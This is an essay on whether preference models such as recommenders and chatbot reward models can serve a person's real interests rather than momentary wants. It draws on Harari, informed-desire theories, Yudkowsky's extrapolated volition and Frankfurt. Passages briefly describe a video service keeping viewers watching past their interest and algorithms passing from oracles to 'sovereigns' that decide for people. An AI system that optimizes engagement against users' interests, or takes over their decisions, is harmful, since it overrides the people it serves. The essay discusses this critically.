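# Can a predictive system serve a person's real interests rather than momentary wants?

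## The question and the terms it needs

A preference model is a statistical model that predicts a person's choices, ratings or answers from data about that person and others. Online shops use such models to pick the products they display, video services use them to choose the next video, and chatbot companies use them to tune their systems' answers. The data come mostly from what people click, choose and say. The question is whether a system built on such data could serve a person's *real interests*, meaning whatever is in fact good for that person. The term is deliberately neutral because philosophers disagree about whether a person's good lies in pleasure, in getting what they want, or in things like health and friendship that may be good for people whether they want them or not.

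### One winter of late evenings

In an invented but ordinary case, Ruth means to be asleep by eleven but watches videos in bed until one. The next day, tired at work, she tells a colleague that she regrets it. This happens often through one winter. A year later she remembers those evenings fondly, as a time when she laughed a lot and learned something about medieval bridges.

At 11:40 p.m., Ruth wants to watch another video. This is her *momentary preference*, meaning what a person wants or is drawn to at the time of acting. The video service cannot observe what she wants and only has a log of what played. If someone concludes from two hours of viewing in the log that she prefers videos to sleep, they are ascribing to her a *revealed preference*, which is a preference an observer infers from a person's choices. The inference assumes that she was choosing what she wanted. The log cannot confirm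 this, because it would look the same if she had fallen asleep at midnight with the videos still playing.

When asked at nine in the evening, she says she wants to be asleep by eleven. The next day, when a colleague asks, she says she should have stopped. Both are *stated preferences*, what a person says they want when asked. She gave up nothing by stating either one, and she may have expressed regret about the late night to her colleague just to be polite.

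Suppose that one Sunday she thinks it over. She weighs the tired mornings against having no other hours in the day to herself than those two, and decides that she wants to stop at midnight on work nights and doesn't mind about Fridays. This is her *reflective preference*, what a person wants after thinking the matter through, and it matches neither the log nor what she told the colleague. Her *informed preference* is what she would want if she had the relevant facts, such as facts about her own sleep, and reasoned without error. It is hypothetical, so nobody can observe it, though some philosophers define a person's good by it.

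*Endorsement* is a person's approval, on reflection or in hindsight, of a choice or of an influence on them. Ruth withholds it the next morning but grants it a year later, when she remembers the evenings fondly. She could also endorse the evenings and still object to the autoplay setting that carried her from one video to the next, so her answer depends on what exactly she is asked to approve. *Test-retest consistency* is how often a person gives the same answer when asked again later. If Ruth calls the late nights a mistake one week and a pleasure the next, a single fixed prediction of her answer will be wrong in at least one of those weeks.

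At eleven o'clock, a system designed to serve Ruth well would therefore act differently depending on which of four standards it used. It would play the next video to satisfy her momentary preference, stop immediately to satisfy her stated preference, stop in an hour to satisfy her reflective preference, or let the evening continue to suit her later memory of it.

### Harari's claim

The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari gave the hopes and fears about this subject their best-known expression. His book *Homo Deus* (2016) closes by asking what will become of society and daily life once algorithms without consciousness know people better than they know themselves. Razinsky (2023), in *Better than they know themselves*, finds the same phrase among technology executives, journalists and critics, some of whom celebrate the idea while others warn about it.

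Harari rejects a view he attributes to liberalism, that each of us has a single, authentic inner self which is free and which nobody else can see into, so nobody else may choose for us. In passages quoted in Torenberg's *Dataism (and a new podcast, first episode w/ Marc Andreessen)*, he argues that a human being is an assemblage of many biological algorithms with no single inner voice, and that genes and environment shape what those algorithms do. He concludes that an external algorithm could in theory know us much better than we can know ourselves.

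"In theory" is an important qualifier there. If the premises are true, they remove one reason for thinking such knowledge impossible, but they are not evidence that any system has it or soon will. Harari hedges similarly. In the transcript of a talk on the book, Carnegie Council's *Homo Deus* (2017), he calls his scenarios possibilities rather than forecasts, and he presents trust in algorithms as the creed of "dataism", a new worldview he is describing. A hostile essay in New Politics collects such hedges from his books and sets them beside passages that omit them.

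Part of the case against a single inner self comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's experiments on pain and memory, which Harari retells. Harari distinguishes an *experiencing self*, the person as they feel each passing moment, from a *narrating self*, the person as they remember, judge and tell the story of their life. On Harari's account, the narrating self also makes the big decisions. Kahneman calls it the "remembering self". In an interview excerpted in *daniel kahneman* (2017), he says that people want good memories and a good story about their lives.

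The two selves can work against each other. Eliason's *Homo Deus*, a page of excerpts from Harari's book of the same name, reproduces his example in which the narrating self makes a New Year's resolution to diet and go to the gym, and a week later the experiencing self orders pizza and turns on the television. Chace's review of the book, *Week Three*, quotes a version in which the experiencing self asks Cortana, Microsoft's voice assistant, to order the pizza, which raises the question of what Cortana should do. Chace takes Harari to believe that such an assistant will know us better than we know ourselves and choose more wisely than we would in almost all circumstances.

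Ruth's evenings look like the pizza example, but two selves are too few to describe them. The narrating self resolves to sleep at eleven, regrets the night at work the next day, and tells the fond story a year later. An assistant instructed to side with the narrating self would still have no basis for deciding whether to stop the videos. Harari raises a similar difficulty in a passage Eliason excerpts about devices that could quiet unwanted voices in the head. Harari asks how anyone is to decide which voices to silence if none of them is the authentic one, and the same question applies to Cortana.

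### Three claims in one phrase

Saying that an algorithm knows a person better than they know themselves conflates three claims: that the system predicts the person well, that it knows what is good for them, and that it should therefore decide for them.

Prediction is the easiest of these to believe. *When Artificial Intelligence Knows Too Much (or Too Little) About You* (Lev-Ram, 2019) reports that Harari told an audience at Stanford that he did not realise he was gay until he was 21, and that an AI system could have worked it out sooner. This is an illustration and not a test, since no system made the prediction. But it shows that a good test would need a fact about the person that someone can check afterwards, in this case Harari's later understanding of himself.

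Predicting what someone will do is different from knowing what is good for them. ServiceSpace's *When Tech Knows You Better Than You Know Yourself*, an interview with Harari and the technology critic Tristan Harris, opens with the remark that YouTube can keep people watching long after it is in their interest to stop. If so, the service predicts its viewers very well, and that accuracy is part of what harms them. On Ruth's worst nights, every forecast that she would press play was correct.

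Harari shifts between the two claims in his talk. He describes a Kindle e-reader that records which pages someone reads slowly and where they give up, then one that monitors the reader's face for laughter and boredom, and finally one with sensors for blood pressure and brain activity. These all record the experiencing self. But when he explains why people might hand over their choices, he says that they make terrible mistakes about what to study and whom to marry, and his evidence is that ten years later they call the decision stupid. That judgment comes from the narrating self. A perfect record of Ruth's pulse at midnight would not include what she thought of the winter a year later. Perhaps a model could learn to predict such opinions from pulse data, but someone would first have to collect the opinions to train it.

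Harari says in the talk that an algorithm needs only to be better than the average human for authority to shift to it. In a passage of the book that Chace quotes, algorithms become first oracles, then agents, then sovereigns. An oracle answers questions while a sovereign makes the decisions, and a system could move from the first role to the last without learning anything new about anyone. In an interview, Nautilus' *Yuval Noah Harari Is Worried About Our Souls*, Harari welcomes handing over the driving of cars but calls it a bad idea to give algorithms the authority to decide where people live, whom they marry or how they vote. So even if a system knew for certain that Ruth would be better off asleep, that would not settle whether it may switch off her screen.

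Razinsky objects to the word "better". It might mean that the algorithm knows sooner, more fully, with less bias, or well enough to influence people without their knowledge, and Razinsky accepts that much of this is probably correct. But Razinsky argues that self-understanding is a different kind of thing. It is a continuing effort to make sense of one's own experience, blind spots included, and is part of what makes someone a person. This seems right about Ruth's fond story, which is something she makes of the winter rather than a forecast that an algorithm could improve on. The objection doesn't refute the claim about prediction, since at nine in the evening the log may well be a better guide than Ruth to when she will fall asleep.

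### How a preference model is trained

Harari's simplest example of how such a system works is Amazon, which recommends a book based on a customer's past likes and those of millions of similar people. A small table is enough to show the arithmetic. Four people have rated videos from 1 to 5, and Ruth has not yet seen the one on climbing.

| | Cooking | Chess | Bridges | Climbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
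| Ruth | 5 | 1 | 4 | ? |
| Ivan | 5 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Lena | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Omar | 1 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

To fill the gap, the model first adds up how far each person's ratings are from Ruth's on the three videos they share. The total is 1 point for Ivan, 2 for Lena and 10 for Omar. The model then averages their climbing ratings, giving more weight to people whose ratings are closer to Ruth's. If each weight is one divided by that person's total, Ivan gets 1, Lena 0.5 and Omar 0.1, and the average is (1 × 5 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.1 × 1) / 1.6, or about 4.4. The model therefore predicts that Ruth will like the climbing video, without any information about climbing or about why Ruth likes anything.

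We can test the method by hiding a rating that is already in the table and predicting it. If we hide Ruth's 4 for bridges, the same calculation on the two remaining videos gives about 4.35, which is about 0.35 too high.

At a large service, the table of ratings has millions of rows and is almost entirely empty, so comparing people pair by pair becomes impractical. A common alternative gives every person *u* a short list of numbers *p*ᵤ and every video *i* a list *q*ᵢ of the same length, and predicts the rating by multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Training starts from random numbers and adjusts them in small steps to reduce the total of (actual rating − predicted rating)² over all the ratings on record. Engineers often fill the table with clicks or minutes watched instead of ratings, because people click far more than they rate.

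Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, have people compare two answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such comparisons to score answers, and it tends to give the preferred answer in a pair the higher score. The developers then adjust the language model until its answers score higher. The reward model predicts a judgement that people usually make soon after reading, before anyone has followed the advice and seen the results.

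### The criterion problem

The *criterion* is the measure that counts as the right answer when someone scores a prediction. For the table above, it was the hidden rating. For a model trained on clicks, it is normally other clicks that the engineers held back from training. Such a model can score very high, and the score will be accurate, but it measures only how well the model predicts clicks.

Suppose that on ten nights the service offers Ruth one more video at eleven, each time predicting that she wants it. She presses play on nine of those nights. The next morning, she is glad of it on only two. A year later, she is fond of all nine. The same predictions score nine out of ten if judged by what she played, two out of ten by how she felt the next morning, and nine out of ten by how she felt a year later. More click data would improve the forecast of what Ruth will play, but it would not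 show whether playing it was good for her.

Collecting the morning answers and training on those instead may well be an improvement, but it replaces one criterion with another, and someone needs a reason to trust Ruth on the morning after over Ruth a year later. ArtsJournal, discussing an essay by Harari in the *Financial Times*, treats the contest between self-knowledge and algorithms as a simple empirical question. That is true of navigation, one of Harari's favourite examples, because the driver has typed in the destination and a clock shows who was right about the traffic. Elsewhere, someone has to choose the criterion before the question becomes empirical. Harari makes such a choice in passing in *Homo Deus*, when he imagines a future Google advising a user between two suitors and quoting an 87 per cent probability of greater satisfaction in the long run. Long-run satisfaction is a reasonable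 thing to care about, but it is the narrating self's criterion, and the book's account of the two selves gives no reason to prefer it to the other self's.

The evidence on whether a system could do better than this is of several kinds, and each can answer a different question.

| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Philosophical argument | What would make an evening good for Ruth, and may anyone overrule her about it? |
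| Formal results | What follows about her preferences from her behaviour, and under which assumptions? |
| Laboratory experiments | Do people's experiences, memories and forecasts of the same event agree? |
| Tests of prediction | How closely does a model match the choices and answers people actually give? |
| Medical case study | How well can others, or a model, guess the wishes of patients who cannot speak? |
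| Field experiments | What changes for users when a live feed ranks posts by something other than clicks? |
| Studies of repeated use | Do people's wants shift after long exposure to a system's suggestions? |

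## Philosophical arguments: real interests as what an informed person would want

According to the simplest theory, what is good for people is getting what they actually want. Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, adds that things go worse for someone who wants something that doesn't happen, and notes that most or all supporters give stronger desires more weight. If this is right, anyone who knew everything Ruth wants, and how strongly, would know what is good for her. The theory also makes Ruth's own desires the standard, so nobody can correctly tell her that an evening of medieval bridges is bad for her because opera is finer.

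But people sometimes want things by mistake. crazy88 (a pseudonymous contributor to the web forum LessWrong) and a co-author give the example of someone who wants to drink from a glass of bleach because they think it holds water. In a milder case, suppose Ruth wrongly believes that she can make up for lost sleep at the weekend. She then wants the next video partly because of a false belief, and playing it seems to serve her less well than it would if the belief were true.

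Loeb (1995) finds two intuitions behind the common view that a person's good is what they would prefer if they were informed. The first is that nothing could be good for a person if it had no connection with anything that moves them or could move them. The second, which he calls the epistemic intuition, is that what people want when they know the facts is a better guide to their good than what they want in ignorance. The view goes back at least to the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick.

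### Brandt's test

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the philosopher Richard Brandt turned the idea into a procedure for testing desires. A person gathers the facts that bear on a desire and repeatedly brings them to mind, in an "ideally vivid" way, at moments when they can affect it. The desire is rational if it survives this process and irrational if it fades. Brandt called the process "cognitive psychotherapy", although it needs no therapist and uses only facts and logic. As Rosati (1995) notes, it requires only available information, so the person need not be omniscient.

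Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, retells Brandt's example of a Harvard professor weighing an offer from Los Angeles. Brandt recommends that the professor ask himself whether he would prefer the new post after cognitive psychotherapy. Ruth could ask the same kind of question about early nights. She might dislike them because her parents used to send her to bed as a punishment. If she reminded herself every night at eleven that nobody is punishing her now, the dislike might disappear after some weeks while her wish for two hours to herself stayed as strong as ever. By Brandt's test, only the dislike would then have been irrational.

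*Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter of a longer work on rationality, objects that Brandt has found a way to tell psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, not rational desires from irrational ones. This seems right, because a thought can weaken a desire without being a reason against it. Someone who vividly pictured the workings of the stomach at every meal might lose their appetite without discovering that food is bad for them.

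Brandt counts a desire as irrational only to the extent that repeated reflection *actually* would diminish it, not merely could. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, the book that contains the chapter, objects that this distinction is empty because what "would actually" happen is still hypothetical. That objection goes too far, since hypothetical questions can have answers, such as whether a glass would break if someone dropped it. However, we know the answer about the glass from dropping others like it, and there is no one else just like Ruth to observe.

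### Railton's adviser

Defining a person's good as whatever their fully informed self would want fails when the person's needs depend on their ignorance. crazy88 and a co-author give the example of someone who wants to see a film tonight. This person would benefit from looking up the starting times, but a fully informed version of them would already know the times and have no wish to look them up. The definition therefore implies that looking up the times would do this person no good, which is absurd.

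The philosopher Peter Railton avoided the problem in 1986 by adding a step. He imagines the person "fully and vividly informed" about themselves and their circumstances, and free of errors in reasoning and in choosing means to their ends. The person's good is what this informed self would want the actual person to want in their actual situation. For example, an informed moviegoer doesn't need a list of starting times but would want their uninformed self to find one.

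The difference between what an informed person would want for herself and what she would want for her actual self matters when the actual person has weaknesses, as well as when she lacks facts. An informed Ruth who never acted against her own plans could watch one video and go to sleep, so she would keep the app on her own phone. But she knows that the actual Ruth has never stopped at one video, so she would want the actual Ruth to leave her phone in the kitchen overnight.

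Rosati calls theories of this family "Ideal Advisor" theories, a name that fits Railton's version best. An adviser could easily decide where a phone should be kept overnight. Deciding whether Ruth should have children or leave her job is much harder, because the adviser would have to know what each of the resulting lives is like.

### Whether one mind could compare many lives

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that no adviser could do this and that the approach is unworkable. *Against utilitarianism*, a post by the writer Gwern, reconstructs his argument as a series of dilemmas. If the adviser only reads descriptions of the lives, she misses information that nobody can get without having certain experiences. If she instead lives the lives one after another and remembers them all, by the fortieth she is no longer living as Ruth would. She can't be surprised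 by a first love, and with all she knows she would probably make different choices, which would make it a different life.

The remaining option is what Sobel calls the amnesia model, in which the adviser forgets each life before starting the next, then recovers all the memories at once. crazy88 and the co-author describe Sobel's two objections to it. First, suddenly remembering a life alongside all the others may be very unlike living it, so the adviser may still misjudge it. Second, the process might drive her insane. One could stipulate that she stays sane, but perhaps anyone who could stay sane through it would be too different from Ruth to speak for her.

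Rosati goes further and doubts that the idea of such an adviser is coherent. Norlin (1995), reviewing her article, explains the point with ice cream. Choosing between liquorice and peach is easy to imagine, because eating one flavour doesn't change the taste a person brings to the other. Choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness is different, because someone normally has to be a certain sort of person already to appreciate either one fully. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she had no character of her own left from which to prefer one.

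Norlin observes that Rosati doesn't show that the adviser is impossible and can only insist that one is vexing to imagine. Sobel's first step is also open to doubt. Anton Tupa, in a doctoral thesis that Gwern quotes, finds it hard to see why evaluating an experience should require knowing what it is like. Many comparisons are also easy. One reader of Gwern's post imagines Alice, who spends her only day of life with a good book, and Bob, who spends his being beaten up by angry baboons. An adviser wouldn't need amnesia to tell that Alice had the better day.

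Another reader suggests accepting that some lives can't be ranked against each other. If some well-informed versions of a person would recommend life A and others life B, then perhaps neither life is better, much as there is no exact number of hairs at which a man becomes bald. This looks like the best reply to Sobel, but it means the theory would give no answer to some of the biggest choices people make, which are the ones Harari expects people to want an algorithm's advice on.

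Gwern replies that Sobel demands an adviser who never errs, which no system of ethics could supply. If the adviser may make mistakes, she can work from incomplete knowledge as people do. Mistakes are tolerable if she is used to *estimate* Ruth's good. But if her verdict is what *makes* something good for Ruth, there is nothing for her to be mistaken about, and two conflicting verdicts can't both define the same good.

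### The order and presentation of the facts

Brandt's test is a process that acts on a person over time, so its result may depend on the order of the steps. Imagine that Ruth's desire to stay up has a strength of 8. Learning one fact halves the desire, and learning another lowers it by 2. If the halving comes first, she ends at 2, and if it comes second, she ends at 3. If her desire for sleep has a strength of 2.5, she goes to bed in the first case and stays up in the second, even though she has fully absorbed the same two facts in both. If *f* and *g* stand for the effects of two facts on a set of desires *D*, "what she would want if informed" has a single answer only if *f*(*g*(*D*)) = *g*(*f*(*D*)), and the same has to hold for every other pair of facts. Brandt's definition doesn't guarantee this equality.

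Velleman objects that the same fact can be presented in different ways, which may affect what a person wants. Suppose that sleeping too little raises Ruth's yearly risk of some illness from 2 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000. She could picture one more person falling ill in a hall of a thousand, tell herself that her risk goes up by half, or watch a film about one patient. All three presentations are accurate and could be made as vivid as anyone likes, but they may well leave her wanting different things. The single "ideally vivid" representation that Brandt asks for may therefore not exist.

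A defender could count only the desires that stay the same in every order and under every accurate presentation. The aversion to bleach would easily qualify, but the desires behind many of Ruth's closer decisions would not, so the theory would again leave those decisions unsettled. Otherwise, someone has to pick one order and one presentation as the right ones, and that choice settles part of what is good for Ruth.

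### The adviser as a stranger

Even if an adviser reached a clear verdict, Ruth might ask why she should care. Norlin's account of Rosati uses the example of a person who freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser has to empathise with her friends to grasp how uncomfortable this makes them, and so would want her to stop. But she has no empathy herself, so the adviser's wishes may matter as little to her as a craving for chocolate pie matters to someone who hates chocolate. Rosati's principle, which is the first of Loeb's two intuitions, is that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. Rosati argues that full information can break this connection, which was supposed to make the theory attractive.

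In Sobel's more alarming version, an adviser who knows what perfection is like might look at the actual person as most of us would look at ourselves after severe brain damage, and conclude that this person would be better off dead. The adviser would be judging by contrast with her own condition, so her conclusion would tell us little about how good the ordinary life is.

Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, defends the theory against Rosati. Beaulieu argues that people have ideals about what sort of person to become, and that if these ideals are among a person's motives, an adviser who has changed in their direction is not a stranger to that person. This reply works for Ruth if she would like to be more disciplined. It does not apply to the friend who enjoys being blunt, because she has no ideal of empathy for the adviser to fulfil. As Norlin says,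 whether real people would care what their advisers wanted is an empirical question.

### Why correct desires at all

*Why idealize?* (Enoch 2005) raises another objection. On this theory, a person's wants make things good for that person, so it is unclear why the wants should be improved before they are consulted. The natural answer is that better-informed wants are more accurate, but this assumes that wants track something independent of them. Enoch uses the example of a watch, in a passage that a reader quotes in the comments on Gwern's post. There is a reason to keep the watch's battery charged because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows, and a weak battery can make the watch wrong. If the watch's reading determined the time, it would always be right, and nobody would have this reason to charge the battery.

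Sobel replied, and Enoch answered him in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. One reply uses an analogy with colour. Norlin describes the standard account, on which a thing is yellow if it would look yellow to a certain kind of person under certain conditions. Colour then depends on how things look, yet we don't trust how they look under a red lamp. This shows that a property can depend on people's responses even though some conditions make those responses unreliable. But it matters little which light we call normal, whereas a different definition of "informed" could lead Ruth into a different career.

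The bleach example offers a better reply. The thirsty person wants water, and the glass does not contain any. We can correct this mistake by knowing only what they already want and where to find it, without an independent standard of the good. That seems to answer Enoch for errors of this kind. It does not justify giving Ruth the memory of a thousand lives, which might replace her wants instead of showing her how to satisfy them. Enoch's question is therefore harder to answer the more an idealisation changes what a person wants for its own sake.

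### Asking for less information

These difficulties make a modest idealisation attractive. Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments apply only to theories that require a person to know everything. An account based on what a person is *capable* of knowing might avoid them, and Rosati speaks of "ordinary optimal conditions", in which someone is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. These conditions resemble Ruth's on Sunday, if she had also read about sleep.

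According to Gwern, Loeb objects that limiting idealisation to the facts available at the time makes a person's good depend on the science of the day. A smoker in 1900, when nobody had the evidence on lung cancer, might have known all the available facts and still wanted to smoke. On this view, smoking would have been good for him even though it was killing him. Limited idealisation therefore seems more convincing as a rule for giving advice, since nobody can advise on facts that no one has, than as a definition of what is good for someone.

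### Keeping to actual desires

Some philosophers think it was a mistake to move from actual desires to informed ones. Murphy (1999) observes that Sobel's and Rosati's arguments threaten desire theories only if those theories need the extra information, and one can defend a "simple" theory that counts only actual desires. Such a theory must still account for cases like the bleach example, in which a person wants something harmful because they lack information.

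A short essay, *Desires Based on False Beliefs* (2010), argues from what these desires are for that they don't require an appeal to informed desires. Most desires based on false beliefs are conditional. Someone who wants to harm Joe because he believes Joe has wronged him normally wants to harm him only *if* that is true. If Joe is innocent, harming him doesn't give the man what he wanted. The rarer person who wants to harm Joe regardless has a desire that doesn't depend on the belief, even if learning the truth would happen to make it go away.

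Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, also mentions the reply that what is best for a person is the outcome with the greatest balance of satisfied over frustrated desires, counting later ones. Drinking the bleach fails this test because it satisfies one desire but frustrates nearly all the others.

Adding up desires has a well-known problem, which Heathwood illustrates with a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Someone injects you with an addictive drug that gives neither pleasure nor pain. Every morning you wake with an extremely strong desire for another dose, and you always have one at hand. Each day adds another strong, satisfied desire, but it is hard to believe that you are better off. In another case, from Warren Quinn, a man is in a strange state that disposes him to turn on every radio he sees, apparently for no reason.

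Heathwood responds by separating two senses of wanting. In the behavioural sense, a person wants something if they are disposed to try to get it. In the other sense, they are genuinely attracted to it, and only satisfying desires of this second kind is good for them. The man with the radios is disposed to turn them on but finds nothing appealing about doing so. The distinction also explains why a smoker who spends a month resisting cigarettes has a bad month, even though not smoking is what he most wants throughout. Heathwood considers theories of idealised desire untenable, but leaves the argument to other work.

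His distinction is important for preference models because a log of clicks records wanting in the behavioural sense. Ruth may swipe to the next video the way the man reaches for the radio, without any real attraction to it. But on many nights she is laughing, so the attraction is genuine and counts under the theory. It must then be weighed against whatever she wants the next day, and how to weigh wants that conflict or change is a separate problem.

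### Goods that do not depend on wanting

Another response is to stop defining a person's good by their wants. On *objective* theories, some things are good for people whether they want them or not, usually including health, friendship, knowledge and achievement. Hedonists, who hold that only pleasure is good in itself, also don't require that a person want it. Mistaken desires are not a problem for these theories. Bleach is bad for the thirsty person because it destroys their health, and we can know this without imagining what an adviser would want for them.

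The difficulty is again Rosati's principle. If Ruth cared nothing for knowledge, however long she thought about it, it is hard to see what makes the facts about bridges good *for her*. Somebody also has to decide what goes on the list. One comment on Gwern's post connects the list with desire by asking *why* people's desires change as they learn more. The causes might turn out to be familiar ones, such as fun, intimacy, knowledge and autonomy. With a good enough theory of these causes, we could consult the theory instead of the imaginary advisers. The list would then be at least partly a matter for research. An objective theorist and an informed-preference theorist would still give different advice for a person whose informed desires don't follow the pattern.

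### A machine to work out the answer

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes having a machine work out what people would want. He introduces the idea with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this and hands him box A does what Fred asked without helping him. Yudkowsky calls what Fred wants in this deeper sense his *volition*, and calls working it out from knowledge about Fred "extrapolation".

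The proposal concerns all of humanity, not only Fred. A superintelligent AI would act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be, and had grown up further together. It would act only where these extrapolated wishes agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement, gives the example that after this extrapolation, nearly everyone might agree that they don't want to become paperclips but still disagree about the best pizza toppings.

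In comments on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, an article by crazy88 and a co-author, Yudkowsky explains how the calculation might work for one person. The AI first builds a model that accurately predicts the person's decisions, including the decision to drink the bleach because they think it is water. It then separates what the person values for its own sake from what they believe, replaces their beliefs with its own more accurate ones, and runs the model again. The corrected model does not choose the glass, because the person values water and the glass holds bleach. Yudkowsky admits that a faithful model of human decisions would be very messy and that getting a coherent set of values out of it is most of the work. The original essay calls the central step "something complicated".

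Yudkowsky names three ways an extrapolation can become unreliable. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when there is a 30 per cent chance that someone will want a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction. Ruth's volition is muddled if she would be equally annoyed at having watched the video and at having missed it. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. Fred would accept box B at once, but he might not understand the wishes of a Fred with centuries more education. When spread and muddle are too great, Yudkowsky thinks the AI should leave the matter open, ask a programmer or shut down rather than guess. He also warns human helpers not to extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily agree to.

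Several of the objections also apply to extrapolation. One, from Sobel, is what crazy88 and the co-author call "too many voices". A person's outlook changes, so there is a different informed self for every moment of a life, and their advice may conflict. The two writers think this is just as much a problem for extrapolation. They suggest borrowing the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a parliament, in which many versions of the person, extrapolated from different times and along different paths, vote and make trades. No member needs to live more than one life, which removes the amnesia problem but also means that no member can compare all the lives. The choice of which versions to include also matters. One commenter asks why a vote should settle conflicts within a single person if it isn't accepted as the final answer when different people's interests conflict.

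Yudkowsky answers some of the rest. He denies that the best judge of a life is someone living it. An addicted version of himself would think heroin a wonderful idea, but he does not want that to count as a reason to give it to him. He wants his present values to judge the possible futures. This protects him from the drug, but it also gives authority to his present self, whose judgment the adviser was supposed to correct. He attributes the adviser's mistake in thinking Ruth better off dead to the human tendency to feel losses about twice as strongly as gains. A machine that evaluated outcomes instead of gains and losses would not count Ruth's life as one long loss. That is plausible for this bias, provided somebody has recognised it as a bias and told the machine to remove it.

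Whoever designs the calculation still has to decide in what order, and how, to present the new knowledge to the model. crazy88 and the co-author stress that extrapolation is meant to find out what is good for people with reasonable accuracy, not to define it. This excuses small errors and gives the AI a reason to correct Fred's beliefs, just as there is a reason to charge the watch. But a watch's accuracy is judged against the time. If extrapolation gives only an estimate, Enoch's challenge takes a new form, because someone still has to say what the extrapolation estimates.

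### What a predictor would have to estimate

| Theory | What the predictor must estimate for Ruth | What someone could observe |
|---|---|---|
| Actual desires | What she wants, how strongly, and (for Heathwood) whether it attracts her | Her choices, her answers, signs of enjoyment |
| Brandt's test | Which of her desires would survive repeated exposure to the available facts | Her desires before and after she takes in some of the facts |
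| Railton's adviser | What a fully informed Ruth would want her to want | Her response to a few corrections |
| Objective goods | How an evening affects her health, friendships and knowledge | Hours slept, friends seen, things learned |
| Extrapolated volition | What she would want with better knowledge and more thought, and how certain that is | Whether she agrees when someone explains a short-distance result |

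An experiment can test the small corrections. Researchers could record a model's prediction of what Ruth will want once she has read about lost sleep, give her the reading, and then ask her what she wants. With many volunteers, they could randomize the order and presentation of the facts and see whether the answers agree. Agreement would be some evidence that people have an informed preference to predict, at least on that subject. If people's answers depended heavily on which facts they read first, they would have no single informed preference for a model to predict.

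Such an experiment measures only what people prefer after reflecting on a little more information, and reflection may itself make some choices worse. No experiment can give someone full information. Two models could make the same predictions about what Ruth will want after any reading she could finish in her lifetime, but different predictions about what she would want if she knew every relevant fact. No test that anyone could run would distinguish them. Objective theories make measurement easier, since a clock and a diary record most of what the predictor needs to know about Ruth's evening. But those records can't confirm that sleep belongs on the list of things that are good for her, or show how many hours of sleep a friendship is worth.

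## Philosophical arguments: which of a person's conflicting wants is their own

More information would not resolve every conflict between Ruth's wants. She could know everything about sleep and still, at 11:40 at night, want both to watch another video and to put the phone down. Theories of informed preference correct wants that rest on a mistake, but neither of these wants has to rest on one. Another approach is to identify which of the two is really her own. If one of them is, a system could serve that one and treat the other as something that happens to her, like a headache.

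### Three addicts

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt starts from the fact that people have wants about their wants. Wanting a drug is a *first-order* desire, and wanting to have that desire, or to be rid of it, is a *second-order* desire. A person can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. For example, a doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug to understand his patients, but not want to take it. Frankfurt is mainly concerned with *second-order volitions*, which are wants for a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act.

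He imagines three addicts with the same physical condition, all of whom take the drug whenever the craving comes. The unwilling addict hates his addiction, tries everything he can think of to overcome it, and always fails. The wanton addict may also feel some desire to abstain, but he does not care which of his desires wins. The willing addict is delighted with his condition, and if the craving began to fade he would take steps to revive it.

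The unwilling addict wants to act on his desire to abstain, not on his craving. In Frankfurt's terms, he *identifies* with the desire to abstain, which makes it "more truly his own", and withdraws from the craving. This is why he can sensibly say that a force other than himself makes him take the drug, even though that force is a desire in his own mind. The wanton addict can't say this, because he identifies with neither desire.

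Ruth resembles the unwilling addict on work nights and the willing one on Fridays. The log of what played is the same on both kinds of night, just as a record of doses would be the same for all three addicts. If this account is right, the data that a video service mostly learns from doesn't include the fact that determines which want is hers.

But Frankfurt was explaining what it is to be a person with free will, and he did not claim that second-order volitions show what is good for a person. In a footnote he allows that people may form them capriciously and irresponsibly, without serious thought about what is at stake. A teenager who wants to crave cigarettes because his older cousin does, and wants that craving to make him smoke, has a second-order volition in favour of smoking, but this is no evidence that smoking would be good for him.

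### Where the hierarchy stops

Second-order desires can also conflict. Ruth might want her wish for sleep to win, but want to be less ruled by her wish to be sensible. She could form a third-order desire about which of these should prevail, then a fourth-order desire about that one. Frankfurt sees no theoretical limit to the series, but thinks a person can end it without being arbitrary by committing decisively to a desire. In his view, the person has then decided that no further question about that desire remains, and the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders.

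Watson argues in *Free Agency* (1975) that this reply is either weak or self-defeating. A second-order desire is itself a desire, so adding one to a conflict gives a person more competing desires without giving any of them special standing. A person could be as indifferent about which second-order desire wins as the wanton is about his cravings. And if the decisive commitment is what makes a desire someone's own, the hierarchy is unnecessary, because people can commit themselves directly to a course of action.

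Frankfurt returned to the problem in *Identification and Wholeheartedness*, which *Desires and Beliefs* (2014) cites as a further development of his idea. He compares the person to someone checking a sum, who can reasonably stop once they are confident that another check would give the same result. This makes stopping look less arbitrary, but a sum has a right answer for the checks to find. Ruth could be just as confident that she will go on approving of her ambition however often she asks herself, and this would show that her approval is stable without showing that it is correct.

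In his own proposal, Watson distinguishes desiring something from *valuing* it, which means thinking it good or worthwhile. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet, yet see nothing good in doing so, not even a slight good that other considerations outweigh. More often, people value what they desire but desire it more strongly than they value it. On this view, a person's values are the principles and ends that they would say define a good, fulfilling and defensible life, when they are calm and not deceiving themselves. A want is their own when it comes from these values.

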